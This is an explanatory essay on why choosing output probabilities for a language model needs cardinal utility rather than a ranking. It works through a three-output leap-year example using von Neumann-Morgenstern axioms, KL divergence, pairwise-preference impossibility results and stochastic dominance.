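# Why choosing probabilities over outputs requires cardinal utility, and when a ranking is enough

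## Rankings, utilities and probabilities over outputs

Language models and many other AI systems sample their outputs, so they may answer the same prompt differently each time. Training adjusts the probabilities of the possible answers, but the people who judge those answers mostly say only which ones are better than others. According to an old claim in decision theory, the study of how to choose among options whose results may be uncertain, choosing well among probabilities over outcomes requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another, and a ranking of the outcomes does not contain that information.

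### One prompt and three outputs

Suppose a system has to answer the prompt "How many days does a leap year have?" and can produce only three outputs. "Output" always means a complete response, not a single word. Output A is correct and clear, giving only the number 366. Output B is correct but clumsy, a long paragraph on calendars with the number near the end. Output C gives 365, which is wrong. Few people would dispute ranking A first, B second and C third.

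A real language model builds a response out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a probability given the prompt and the tokens before it. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) write the probability of a whole response as the product of these token probabilities in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. If B were two tokens long, with probability 0.5 for the first token and 0.6 for the second given the first, B would have probability 0.3. So a system that works token by token still has a probability for each complete output.

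For each prompt, a policy assigns a probability to every possible output. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) define a stochastic policy the same way in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. With one prompt and three outputs, a policy is three probabilities that add up to 1, such as 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C.

Decision theorists call any probability distribution over outcomes a lottery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a 50% chance of $100, a 30% chance of $300 and a 20% chance of $200. If the prizes are outputs instead of money, the lottery is a policy for one prompt. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) treats language models this way, as maps from prompts to lotteries over responses. A system that always produces A also has a lottery, which gives A probability 1 and is usually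 called a sure output.

Unlike a casino gambler, who picks from lotteries whose odds somebody else has set, the trainer of this toy system sets the odds. In principle the trainer can choose any three probabilities that add up to 1, so there are infinitely many options even though there are only three outputs. A ranking of the outputs therefore doesn't by itself rank the options. For example, the order A, B, C gives no obvious answer to whether it is better to produce B every time or to produce A half the time and C the other half.

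### What finishing places leave out

A ranking shows which of two things is better, but not how much better. Finishing places in a race, for example, record only the order of the runners, so the runner-up may have lost by a hundredth of a second or by a whole lap. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, called scales of this type ordinal. Replacing the numbers on an ordinal scale with any others that keep the order (an increasing transformation) loses no information, because the scale records only order.

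So it makes sense to compare two places, but not to add or average them. Suppose Ana finishes first and fourth in two races, and Ben finishes second in both. If the organisers award 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for the first four places, Ben wins the championship by 6 points to 5. If they award 10, 6, 4 and 3, Ana wins by 13 to 12. Both tables give more points for better places, and the race results don't favour either table, so the organisers have to decide how much a win is worth.

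With temperature, by contrast, the relative sizes of steps stay the same when Celsius is converted to Fahrenheit. Going from 20 to 40 °C is twice as large a step as going from 10 to 20 °C. In Fahrenheit the three readings are 50, 68 and 104, so the steps are 18 and 36. Comparisons of averages also stay the same. A town with 10 °C on one day and 30 °C on the next is warmer on average than a town with 18 °C on both, and the Fahrenheit averages, 68 and 64.4, put the towns in the same order. Ratios of temperatures do change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, since the Celsius zero is arbitrary; in Fahrenheit the readings are 140 and 86.

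On an interval scale such as Celsius, one can multiply every number by the same positive constant and add another constant, as in converting to Fahrenheit, without changing the ratios of differences. When numbers of this kind measure how good things are, economists and philosophers call them cardinal utility. Cardinal utility requires only that one can say whether the step from C to B is larger than the step from B to A, and by what factor. It does not require an absolute zero of goodness or a natural unit.

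Stevens generalised from these observations that a statistic suits a scale if it stays the same under every transformation the scale permits. The middle item in a list stays in the middle under any order-preserving change, so medians suit ordinal scales, while means need at least an interval scale. Stevens tolerated breaches of this rule, observing that psychologists routinely averaged ordinal scores, often with fruitful results, and that the error depends on how unequal the true intervals are. Someone who averages quality ratings for AI outputs can use the same defence only if they have some reason to think the intervals are roughly equal.

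### Two scales with the same order

The example needs scores for A, B and C, and it has two sets of them.

| | A (correct, clear) | B (correct, clumsy) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Scale H | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Scale L | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Scales H and L are named for whether B sits high or low. Scale H suits a user who wants the right number and does not much mind searching for it. On this scale, the step from C up to B is twice the step from B up to A. Scale L suits a screen with room for only one line, where a long paragraph is not much better than an error. On this scale, the step from B up to A is twice the step from C up to B. Both scales rank A above B and B above C.

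H and L are different interval scales. Any change of zero and unit, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, that leaves 3 at 3 and 0 at 0 must also leave 2 at 2, so no such change turns one scale into the other. Because the scales share endpoints, if a rule gives different probabilities under H and L, the difference must come from the position of B rather than from a shift of the zero or a change of unit.

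The reference model is the starting policy, from which training should not stray too far. Halpern and colleagues describe it as typically a pretrained model that has been trained further on example answers. Real reference models are far from uniform, but the one in the table gives each output probability 1/3 so that no output is favored at the start and the arithmetic stays short.

To test whether a rule for turning scores into probabilities needs more than a ranking, we can apply it once with scale H and once with scale L. If the probabilities differ, this one example proves that the ranking is not enough for that rule. If they agree, the ranking might still not be enough, because another pair of scales with the same ranking could give different probabilities.

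Two crude rules show how the test works. The first produces each output with a probability proportional to its score. Its probabilities are 0.6, 0.4 and 0 on H, but 0.75, 0.25 and 0 on L, so it requires more than a ranking. It also requires more than cardinal utility, because adding 1 to every score on H, which changes nothing on an interval scale, changes the probabilities to 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. The second rule always returns the reference model. It gives the same probabilities on H and L simply because it ignores the scores, and it produces the wrong answer a third of the time, so passing the test doesn't show that a rule is good.

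The choice between H and L matters in practice because of how developers collect judgments. Halpern and colleagues explain that in the standard procedure, an annotator sees two responses to a prompt and marks the better one, and that developers often break longer rankings into pairs. If one annotator had H in mind and another had L, and neither made mistakes, both would mark A over B, B over C and A over C.

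### Expected utility and KL divergence

The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the outputs' utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

EU = p(A) · u(A) + p(B) · u(B) + p(C) · u(C)

The reference model's expected utility is (3 + 2 + 0)/3, or about 1.67, on scale H and (3 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 1.33, on scale L. The policy with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has an expected utility of 1.8 + 0.6 + 0 = 2.4 on H and 1.8 + 0.3 + 0 = 2.1 on L. It beats the reference model on both scales, and would do so on any other scale with the same order, because it moves probability from B and C to A. The disputes are about pairs of lotteries that are harder to compare, where one gives a higher chance of A but also a higher chance of C.

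KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution lies from another. For each output, take the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, take the logarithm, and average the results using the policy's probabilities as weights:

KL = Σ p(y) · ln [ p(y) / p_ref(y) ]

For the policy 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, the three ratios are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.3, and their natural logarithms are 0.588, −0.105 and −1.204. Weighting these by the policy's probabilities and adding them gives a divergence of 0.353 − 0.032 − 0.120, or about 0.20. The reference model's divergence from itself is 0. A policy that always produces A has a divergence of ln 3, about 1.10, the highest possible in this example.

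A policy that always produces C also has a divergence of 1.10. The formula doesn't include utilities, so the divergence doesn't show whether a change is an improvement or a deterioration, and it is the same whether H or L is the right scale. Unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on the order of the two distributions, and swapping them changes the 0.20 to 0.24. If a policy gave some probability to an output that the reference model never produces, the divergence would be infinite. Common training methods subtract a multiple of the divergence from expected utility. According to Halpern and colleagues, this keeps the new policy from drifting too far from the reference.

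### The claim and the two questions inside it

The claim that choosing probabilities over outputs requires cardinal utility is a case of a more general one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), that evaluating lotteries consistently requires an interval-valued utility function. The entry compares two even-chance lotteries, one over outcomes with ordinal utilities 2 and 4, the other over outcomes with 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, but the second lottery then has the higher average, 5 against 3.

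Whitfill and Slocum extend the claim to AI training. They prove that no algorithm using only pairwise comparisons can always select the most preferred model from a set of feasible ones. In their proof, one model is better on one prompt and a rival model is better on another. Two possible developers agree on every comparison but differ in how much they care about each prompt, so they prefer different models. Their comparison data are identical, so the algorithm returns the same model for both, which is the wrong model for one of them. The trade-off here is between prompts, while in the leap-year example it is between the chances of A, B and C on a single prompt. Whitfill and Slocum also assume that the developer's preferences satisfy the axioms behind expected utility, and a critic of the claim could dispute that assumption.

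The plain form combines two questions that can have different answers. The first is whether ranking lotteries requires cardinal information. The encyclopedia's illustration shows that averages of ordinal numbers are unstable, but not that a sensible ranking of lotteries has to use averages. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 theorem is the classic attempt to show that it does, by deriving expected utility from conditions on preferences among lotteries.

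A system can sample without ranking lotteries, just as a tossed coin lands heads with probability 1/2 without comparing that lottery with others. Zeng and colleagues describe two accounts of why a chooser might do different things in the same situation. On the random-utility account, the chooser compares single options, but a random error is added to each option's score, so the choice varies from one occasion to the next. The errors produce the probabilities, and the chooser never compares lotteries. On the perturbed-utility account, the chooser picks the distribution with the highest expected utility after subtracting a penalty, such as the divergence from a default policy. When there are two options that start out equally likely, the formulas that Zeng and colleagues give for these accounts can yield exactly the same probabilities, so the frequencies alone can't show whether the chooser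 ranked lotteries.

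## Von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument applied to outputs

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume only that a person can judge which of two lotteries is better, and that these judgments satisfy four conditions. It follows that the person ranks lotteries as if they had given every outcome a score and compared the lotteries' average scores. In the leap-year example, this person is the developer, who decides how often the system should produce A, B and C. Whitfill and Slocum also prefer to treat the preferences in their theorems as a single developer's, which sets aside the problem of combining many people's views.

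### The four axioms

Three numbers in brackets give a lottery's probabilities for A, B and C, so (0.5, 0, 0.5) produces A half the time and C the other half.

Completeness means that for any two lotteries, the developer either prefers one or finds them equally good. This includes pairs that nobody would think to compare unprompted, such as (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.35, 0.3, 0.35). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, completeness is more convincing for similar options, such as investment portfolios, than for very different ones, such as two more people learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty. Three answers to a question about the calendar are similar enough for completeness to be convincing. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that the developer could fill any gaps in their preferences without breaking the other conditions.

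Transitivity means that if one lottery is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. The usual defence is the money pump. Someone who prefers M to L, N to M and L to N will trade L for M, then M for N, and then pay a little to get L back. They end up with the lottery they started with and less money.

Continuity, applied to the three outputs, means that some lottery between A and C is as good as getting B for certain. A developer who would not accept any chance of a wrong answer, however small, to get a clearer one violates this condition and gives correctness lexicographic priority over clarity. Many people feel the same way about risking their lives for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that these people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, and so accept a tiny chance of death.

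Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change their order. Suppose the developer prefers B for certain to (0.5, 0, 0.5). Mixing each of them half and half with A gives (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.75, 0, 0.25), and by independence the developer must prefer the first. To see why, suppose the system tosses a coin before it answers. On heads it produces A under either policy, so the choice of policy matters only on tails, where the developer faces the original comparison. Since the system gives only one answer, an A it might have given can't make the B it did give better or worse.

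That last step is less convincing when many people use the system. Independence implies that if two outputs are equally good, any mixture of them is as good as either one. A developer who wants different users to get different bedtime stories disagrees, because they value the mixture itself. They can keep the axiom by treating a whole batch of stories as one outcome, but then they have to rank batches, and scores for single stories no longer determine that ranking. This problem does not arise for a factual question with one right answer. Other critics reject independence for reasons unrelated to variety, and some rules that rank lotteries by quantiles or majorities don't require it.

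The theorem also requires two assumptions about the developer. First, they must have preferences over every mixture of lotteries, including policies that no training run would produce. Second, they must judge a two-stage lottery only by its final probabilities. If the system picks one of two policies at random and then samples an output from it, the developer must treat this as a single policy whose probabilities are the weighted averages of the two policies' probabilities.

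### Finding the place of B

Given these axioms, the developer can build a utility scale by assigning two arbitrary numbers, 0 to the worst output, C, and 1 to the best, A. The developer then finds the lottery between A and C that is exactly as good to them as getting B for certain. The utility of B, u(B), is the chance of A in that lottery.

Continuity guarantees that there is such a lottery, and independence guarantees that there is only one. For example, (0.7, 0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0, 0.4) both produce A in 60% of cases and C in another 30%. In the remaining 10%, the first produces A and the second produces C. Since A is better than C, the first lottery must be better by independence. So the lottery keeps improving as the chance of A rises, and it can be as good as B at only one value of that chance.

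The developer could find this point by answering a few questions. With scale H in mind, they would prefer B to a 50% chance of A, but would take the lottery if the chance were 75%. They would choose B at 62.5% and the lottery at 68.75%, and further questions would bring the estimate closer to 2/3. On scale L, the same procedure approaches 1/3. The scores give the same probabilities directly, since B's score of 2 on H is two thirds of the way from 0 to 3, and its score of 1 on L is one third of the way.

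The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this method to Frank Ramsey, who proposed it in 1926, before von Neumann and Morgenstern. In its example, someone ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, and finds a guaranteed trip to Bangkok exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. For this person, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

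Whether the system should produce B every time or toss a coin between A and C depends on the scale, even though both scales rank the outputs the same way. The coin toss has a value of 1/2 on either scale, because it gives A half the time. B, the clumsy correct answer, has a value of 2/3 on scale H, so it is better than the coin toss. On scale L, B has a value of 1/3, so the coin toss is better.

### From one number to every lottery

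The place of B settles every other comparison too. Take the policy (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and a developer with scale H. This developer finds B exactly as good as a 2/3 chance of A with a 1/3 chance of C, so by independence they can put that lottery in the place of B without making the policy better or worse. The 0.3 that belonged to B then splits into 0.2 for A and 0.1 for C, and the policy becomes (0.8, 0, 0.2). Any policy reduces in this way to a lottery between A and C alone, and of two such lotteries, the one with the higher chance of A is better. That chance is

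p(A) · 1 + p(B) · u(B) + p(C) · 0

which is the policy's expected utility. The developer never decided to average anything. The formula is simply what remains after replacing B and adding up the chances of A. The theorem holds in reverse as well: anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms.

The table gives these values for six policies. Each value would be three times as large on the original scales, which run from 0 to 3.

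| Policy (A, B, C) | Value on scale H | Value on scale L |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Reference model | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On scale H, the best of the six policies is the one that is never wrong. On scale L, the best is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), which is wrong a fifth of the time. B for certain comes last on scale L, behind a reference model that is wrong a third of the time. The top three policies come in opposite orders on the two scales. Each step down the table from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) takes 0.2 from B and gives half of it to A and half to C, so each step repeats the choice between B and the coin toss with 0.2 of the probability.

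### Why only the zero and the unit are free

The choice of 0 and 1 for the endpoints was arbitrary, so other numbers must do as well. The theorem settles which ones. Let u be the scale above, with u(B) = p, and suppose that the averages of some other scores, v, put all lotteries in the same order. The developer finds B exactly as good as a chance p of A with C otherwise, so the averages of v have to make these two equal:

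v(B) = p · v(A) + (1 − p) · v(C)

If we write b for v(C) and a for v(A) − v(C), which is positive because A is better than C, the equation becomes v(B) = a · p + b. Since v(A) = a · 1 + b and v(C) = a · 0 + b, all three scores follow the rule v = a · u + b. The same step works for any other output between A and C. Conversely, any scores of the form a · u + b with a > 0 rank all lotteries in the same order as u, because a lottery's average score is a times its expected utility plus b. The developer can therefore change only the zero and the unit of the scale.

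Ratios of differences survive these changes. In the ratio

[v(B) − v(C)] / [v(A) − v(C)]

the constant b disappears in the subtractions and the factor a in the division, and what is left is p. The scores (3, 2, 0), (13, 12, 10) and (300, 200, 0) all give 2/3. But squaring the scores on scale H gives (9, 4, 0), which keeps the order of the outputs and lowers the ratio to 4/9. B then falls below the coin toss.

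For three outputs, the order of the outputs and one number between 0 and 1 determine the developer's entire ranking of the infinitely many lotteries over them. A thousand outputs with no ties would require 998 such numbers, one for each output except the best and the worst, whose utilities can be set to 1 and 0.

Economists argued for years over whether a scale like this should be called cardinal, and in 1958 William Baumol titled an article "The cardinal utility which is ordinal". *Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) traces much of the dispute to a distinction that many participants missed. A scale is absolutely cardinal if one can change only its zero and its unit, whatever formula one uses. It is relatively cardinal if this restriction holds only for a given formula. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility is relatively cardinal, and the formula is the average. Their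 axioms start from only a ranking of lotteries, and any increasing transformation of expected utility gives the same ranking.

For instance, a developer could replace each utility with e raised to that utility, then score a gamble by raising each output's new score to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. On scale H, with endpoints 0 and 1, the new scores for A, B and C would be about 2.72, 1.95 and 1. The coin toss between A and C would score √2.72, or about 1.65, which is still below B, and every other comparison would also stay the same. Yet the difference between B and C would now be about 0.55 of the difference between A and C, instead of 2/3. So the spacing of the scores has meaning only in relation to the formula that uses them.

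Even with the new scores, a ranking of outputs isn't enough. The developer still finds B exactly as good as a 2/3 chance of A, and the new scores reflect this, since 2.72 to the power 2/3 is 1.95. Baccelli and Mongin argue more generally, against the economists who thought the utility was ordinal, that even a relatively cardinal scale allows fewer transformations than an ordinal one. A relatively cardinal scale is enough for choosing policies, because a trainer who maximises expected utility has already chosen the formula.

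### Many prompts

Whitfill and Slocum extend the theorem to systems that answer many prompts by borrowing from the theory of choice under uncertainty. In that theory, an act is a plan with a result for every state of the world. Going for a walk without an umbrella, for example, is pleasant if it stays dry and miserable if it rains. Whitfill and Slocum observe that a language model has the same mathematical form, where the prompts are the states and the policy is the act. The developer fixes the policy without knowing which prompt will arrive, much as the walker leaves home without knowing the weather.

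Their Theorem A.1 then follows from a known result in a 1988 textbook by David Kreps. A developer's preferences over policies satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if there is a reward r(x, y), for each output y to each prompt x, such that the developer ranks policies by

Σₓ Σᵧ π(y | x) · r(x, y)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to output y on prompt x. The reward has to depend on the prompt, because "366" is right for one question and absurd for another. Textbook versions of the theory often assume that a result is equally good in every state, and Whitfill and Slocum drop this assumption as implausible for prompts. The formula also has no separate weight for how common or how important a prompt is, so r has to absorb both.

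Theorem A.2 determines how much freedom is left in r. Two reward functions represent the same preferences exactly when

r₁(x, y) = a · r₂(x, y) + b(x)

with a positive. The factor a is the same for all prompts, while b may differ from one prompt to the next. The proof begins with the fact that if both sums rank policies the same way, one sum must be an increasing function of the other. Mixing two policies also mixes their sums in the same proportion, so this function has to preserve averages, and only a change of zero and unit does that. This gives the common factor a. Now subtract a times the second sum from the first. The result is the same constant for every policy. If the developer then changes the policy on a single prompt and leaves the rest alone, the constant can't move, so on that prompt r₁ − a · r₂ must be the same for every output. That shared value is b(x).

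Suppose the system also has to answer "How many days does February have in a leap year?" The correct reply, 29, has a reward of 1.5, and the wrong reply, 28, has a reward of 0. The first prompt keeps scale H. A policy that produces A on the first prompt and 28 on the second has a total reward of 3. A policy that produces B and 29 is better, with a total of 3.5. Adding 10 to both February rewards makes the totals 13 and 13.5, which leaves the order unchanged. If the original February rewards are halved instead, and those on the first prompt stay the same, the totals become 3 and 2.75 and the order reverses.

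The developer's preferences therefore show how an improvement on one prompt compares with an improvement on the other, but not whether a good answer about February is better, in absolute terms, than a good answer about the year. The five outputs for these two prompts require two numbers beyond the rankings: the position of B on the first prompt, and the size of the step from 28 to 29 compared with the step from C to A. Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility result depends on the second number.

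Theorem A.1 suits developers who judge each answer separately, because a reward summed over prompts cannot represent a preference for consistency between answers. Suppose British and American spelling are equally acceptable on each of two prompts, but the developer wants the system to use the same spelling on both. If American spelling on the second prompt adds to the total when the first answer is American, it adds exactly as much when the first answer is British. The developer's preference conflicts with the independence axiom. Since the developer prefers the all-American and all-British policies to the two inconsistent ones, independence implies that a fair coin toss between the first pair is better than a fair coin toss between the second. But both tosses give each spelling a probability of 1/2 on each prompt, so in this framework they are the same policy.

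### Strength of preference or attitude to risk

The main objection to reading u(B) as a measure of how much better one output is than another dates from the years just after the theorem appeared. *Expected utility* (2002) quotes two of the theory's leading figures, Kenneth Arrow and Leonard Savage. Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept" in 1951, and Savage warned in 1954 against confusing the new function with the older, and in his view almost obsolete, idea of utility in riskless situations.

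The confusion comes easily because the algebra invites it. A developer who prefers B for certain to a coin toss between A and C has

½ u(B) + ½ u(B) > ½ u(A) + ½ u(C)

and rearranging the terms gives

u(B) − u(C) > u(A) − u(B)

The scores alone do not show that this developer prefers B to C more strongly than A to B. According to Baccelli and Mongin, many participants in the post-war debate drew this kind of conclusion. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa argued against it in 1957 on the grounds that a property of the scores has only the meaning that the axioms give it. The axioms are about choices among lotteries and contain nothing about strengths of preference, so if the differences between scores mean anything, they describe an attitude to risk. Baccelli and Mongin accept the argument and add that reading the differences as strengths of preference requires further axioms.

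Suppose one developer, Carla, feels that B lies halfway between C and A, but she dislikes gambling with correctness and will give up a certain B only for at least a 2/3 chance of A. Another developer, David, feels that B lies two thirds of the way from C to A and has no special dislike of risk. Both have u(B) = 2/3 and would make the same choices among lotteries over these outputs, so the theorem's utilities can't be measuring what they feel.

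All of this is correct, but the argument about probabilities still holds. Carla and David would choose the same policy from any set of policies, so the same system suits both. If a trainer could read Carla's feelings and put B at 1/2, the system would treat B and the coin toss as equally good, and she would object because she clearly prefers B. For choosing probabilities, 2/3 is the right number for her whatever her feelings are. *VNM expected utility theory*, a LessWrong post, uses the term "decision utility" for a scale that describes how somebody decides.

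The reply narrows the original claim. "How much better" now means "at what odds would the developer trade", and the number may be wrong for other purposes, such as measuring how much a user loses from a bad answer. Theorists have not always kept to this limit. *Expected utility* quotes Peter Wakker's observation that game theorists also use the function as a unit of exchange between players, which he considered as disputable as using it in welfare theory.

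Strength of preference may still be measurable without lotteries. Baccelli and Mongin defend a proposal by the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who imagined a housewife with a toaster and a waxer. She can trade the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender, and her choice shows which improvement she values more. Baccelli and Mongin think this method can support talk of differences in preference, though the scale it produces is again only relatively cardinal.

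A developer could try the same thing with two equally important prompts, choosing whether to improve C to B on one or B to A on the other. But this choice is also a gamble, because only one of the prompts may arrive. Under Theorem A.1, the same rewards apply both to trades between prompts and to lotteries on a single prompt. If Carla satisfies the axioms, her choice will reflect her 2/3 and not her felt 1/2. A scale of felt strength, however she obtained it, would give the right probabilities only if she is also risk-neutral in the units of that scale.

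### What "requires" means

The order A, B, C doesn't determine a number for B, so the developer supplies one by judging B against lotteries between A and C. The theorem shows that this judgment, with the axioms, fixes all the rest. The cardinal information in the utilities is already in the preferences over lotteries. This may seem circular, but the argument's point is that a consistent ranking of all lotteries contains information that a ranking of the outputs lacks. Choosing probabilities over outputs requires cardinal utility in exactly this sense. For example, the developers with scales H and L rank the outputs the same way but want different policies.

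In this sense of "requires", nobody needs to have scores in mind beforehand. A developer could compare lotteries by intuition without ever writing down a utility, and their answers would still imply one, such as 2/3 or 1/3. The system doesn't need to store a utility function either. But a developer who has no view on how B compares with the coin toss violates completeness, so the theorem gives them no scale.

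The requirement also applies to the ranking of all lotteries, which is far more than most developers need. According to Baccelli and Mongin, Suppes complained that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms assume unrealistically large sets of options and comparisons, and he preferred to work with finite sets. A single comparison may need much less than the exact value of u(B). Choosing between (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) depends only on whether u(B) is above or below 1/2, so a developer who knows that u(B) is between 0.6 and 0.8 can choose the first policy, which is never wrong. The same developer can't yet choose between B for certain and a 70% chance of A with a 30% chance of C.

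## Always producing the top-ranked output

A developer choosing between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C needs to know where B sits between A and C. If the developer controls all three probabilities, they can ignore both options and have the system produce A every time. The ranking is enough to show that this is the best policy, without scale H or scale L, and the expected utility formula gives the same result.

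### Why no mixture beats the best output

Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so mixing two policies mixes their expected utilities in the same proportions. On scale H, for example, (0.5, 0.5, 0) has an expected utility of 2.5, halfway between 3 for A and 2 for B. Every policy is a mixture of the three sure outputs, so its expected utility is a weighted average of their scores and can't exceed the highest one.

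The cost of randomising shows up if we subtract a policy's expected utility from the 3 that A would give:

Shortfall on H = p(B) + 3 · p(C)

Shortfall on L = 2 · p(B) + 3 · p(C)

Producing B loses a different amount of utility on each scale, but on both scales the shortfall is zero only when B and C have probability 0.

Argmax, the rule that always produces the highest-scoring output, therefore gives (1, 0, 0) on both scales. It gives the same policy after any increasing transformation, since such a change leaves the top output on top. In fact it needs less than a ranking. With a thousand outputs, the developer has to know which one is best, and the order of the other 999 makes no difference. (Argmax is not the same as producing the most probable output, which in a badly trained model could be C.)

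*Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) generalises the argument. If the value of a mixture is never higher than the probability-weighted average of the values of its parts, a property called convexity, then no randomised option can beat the best of the options it mixes. Expected utility satisfies this condition with equality, but someone who rejects expected utility can still accept the conclusion if the way they value lotteries is convex.

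This is consistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which is about ranking all lotteries. Picking the best lottery from the complete set doesn't require knowing B's position. So whether a developer needs cardinal utility depends on which lotteries are available.

### A test for sets of lotteries

One lottery first-order stochastically dominates another if, for every output, its chance of producing that output or a better one is at least as high. With three outputs, this means comparing the chance of A and the chance of a correct answer (A or B). The policy (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has chances of 0.6 and 0.9, so it dominates the reference model, which has chances of 1/3 and 2/3. The policy (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) has chances of 0.7 and 0.8. It produces A more often than (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) but is correct less often, so neither dominates the other.

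To connect dominance with expected utility, it helps to add up the utility from the bottom, as Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, does when he presents a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak:

EU = u(C) + [p(A) + p(B)] · [u(B) − u(C)] + p(A) · [u(A) − u(B)]

Every output has a utility of at least u(C). With probability p(A) + p(B), the output is A or B, which adds u(B) − u(C). With probability p(A), it is A, which adds a further u(A) − u(B). For probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) on scale H, the expected utility is 0 + 0.9 · 2 + 0.6 · 1 = 2.4, as before.

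On any scale that ranks A above B and B above C, the steps in utility from C to B and from B to A are both positive. If one lottery dominates another, its chance of A and its chance of B or better are both at least as high, so its expected utility is at least as high on every such scale. If the lotteries differ, at least one of these chances is strictly higher, and so is the expected utility.

The converse also holds. If the first lottery does not dominate the second, then at least one of the two chances is higher in the second lottery. On a scale where the step multiplied by that chance is large enough relative to the other step, the second lottery has the higher expected utility. So one lottery dominates another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high on every scale with the given order. The same argument works for longer lists of outputs, where the formula has more steps.

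Say that a ranking settles the choice from a set of lotteries if some lottery in the set is best on every scale with that ranking. This happens exactly when one lottery in the set dominates all the others. If one does, the equivalence makes it best on every such scale. If none does, then each lottery in the set fails to dominate some other, which has a higher expected utility on some scale with the same ranking. No lottery is then best on every scale, so the ranking doesn't settle the choice.

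| Policies available | Dominant policy | Best on H | Best on L |
|---|---|---|---|
| All policies | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| All that give each output at least 0.1 | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) |
| The six compared on both scales earlier | none | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) |
| B for certain, or A and C half the time each | none | (0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0.5) |

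The full set passes because it includes always producing A, which gives both chances their highest possible value, 1. The second set passes even though it doesn't allow any output to be produced with certainty, so restricting the probabilities doesn't by itself make cardinal utility necessary. Limits on how far a policy may depart from a reference model can pass or fail, depending on how the departure is measured.

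A ranking can narrow the choice even when it doesn't settle it. Among the six policies, (0.5, 0.5, 0) dominates always producing B, the reference model, and the coin toss between A and C, so a developer can discard those three. Among the remaining three, a higher chance of A comes with a lower chance of a correct answer, so choosing between them requires knowing where B's utility lies between those of A and C.

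Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility result depends on the same kind of gap. A third model that was best on both prompts would have satisfied both developers in their example.

### Reasons to randomise anyway

One possible reason to sample even when argmax is optimal is a tie. If "366" and "366 days" are equally good, any split of probability between them is as good as either. Zollman points out that rationality permits a coin toss here but never requires one. Zollman adds that the coin doesn't reduce the number of options, because every possible bias of the coin is another equally good option. A ranking that records ties is enough to identify all the best policies.

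A limit on how far the policy can depart from the reference model can also rule out always producing A, the top-ranked output. The best remaining policy may then have to be a mixture, which assigns positive probability to more than one output.

An opponent can have a similar effect. Icard describes a penalty kick in which the kicker wants to shoot to one side while the goalkeeper dives to the other. Suppose the kicker prefers scoring on the left to scoring on the right, and either to a save. Suppose also that the goalkeeper knows how often the kicker shoots left, dives to whichever side is worse for the kicker, and saves every shot on that side. If the kicker always shoots left, every shot is saved. With utilities of 3, 2 and 0 for the three results, the kicker does best to shoot left 40% of the time, which gives an expected utility of 1.2 whichever way the goalkeeper dives. With utilities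 of 3, 1 and 0, which give the same ranking, the best frequency is 25% and the expected utility is 0.75.

The kicker's expected utility isn't linear here because the goalkeeper's dive depends on the kicker's probabilities. It is the lower of two straight lines, one for each dive, and it peaks where they cross. The case for randomising is weaker when the opponent can't respond to the player's probabilities. As Icard notes, a player of rock-paper-scissors who thinks the opponent is even slightly more likely to play rock should simply play paper.

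The need to explore is a fourth reason to choose at random. A diner who always orders the best dish tried so far may never find a better one, and a trainer whose system always produces A learns nothing about how users would react to an untried output. Choosing at random is an easy way to keep trying things. But a diner who could foresee every possible sequence of orders and results would have a best plan with no randomness in it, and on the last visit would order the dish expected to be best. Icard accepts this, but replies that working out such a plan exactly is computationally intractable. He concludes only that an agent who has run out of time to think should take the option that looks best, even if it involves chance.

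He finds a stronger case in limited memory. In one of his examples, a coin lands heads either 99% or 90% of the time, and an agent watching the tosses has to guess which. The agent has only two internal states, so it can remember only its current guess. The best deterministic rule is to guess 99% until the first tails and 90% from then on. Since tails eventually turns up either way, an agent following this rule is right only about 57% of the time after 200 tosses. An agent that switches back to guessing 99% with a probability of about 0.03 whenever it sees heads is right at least 77% of the time.

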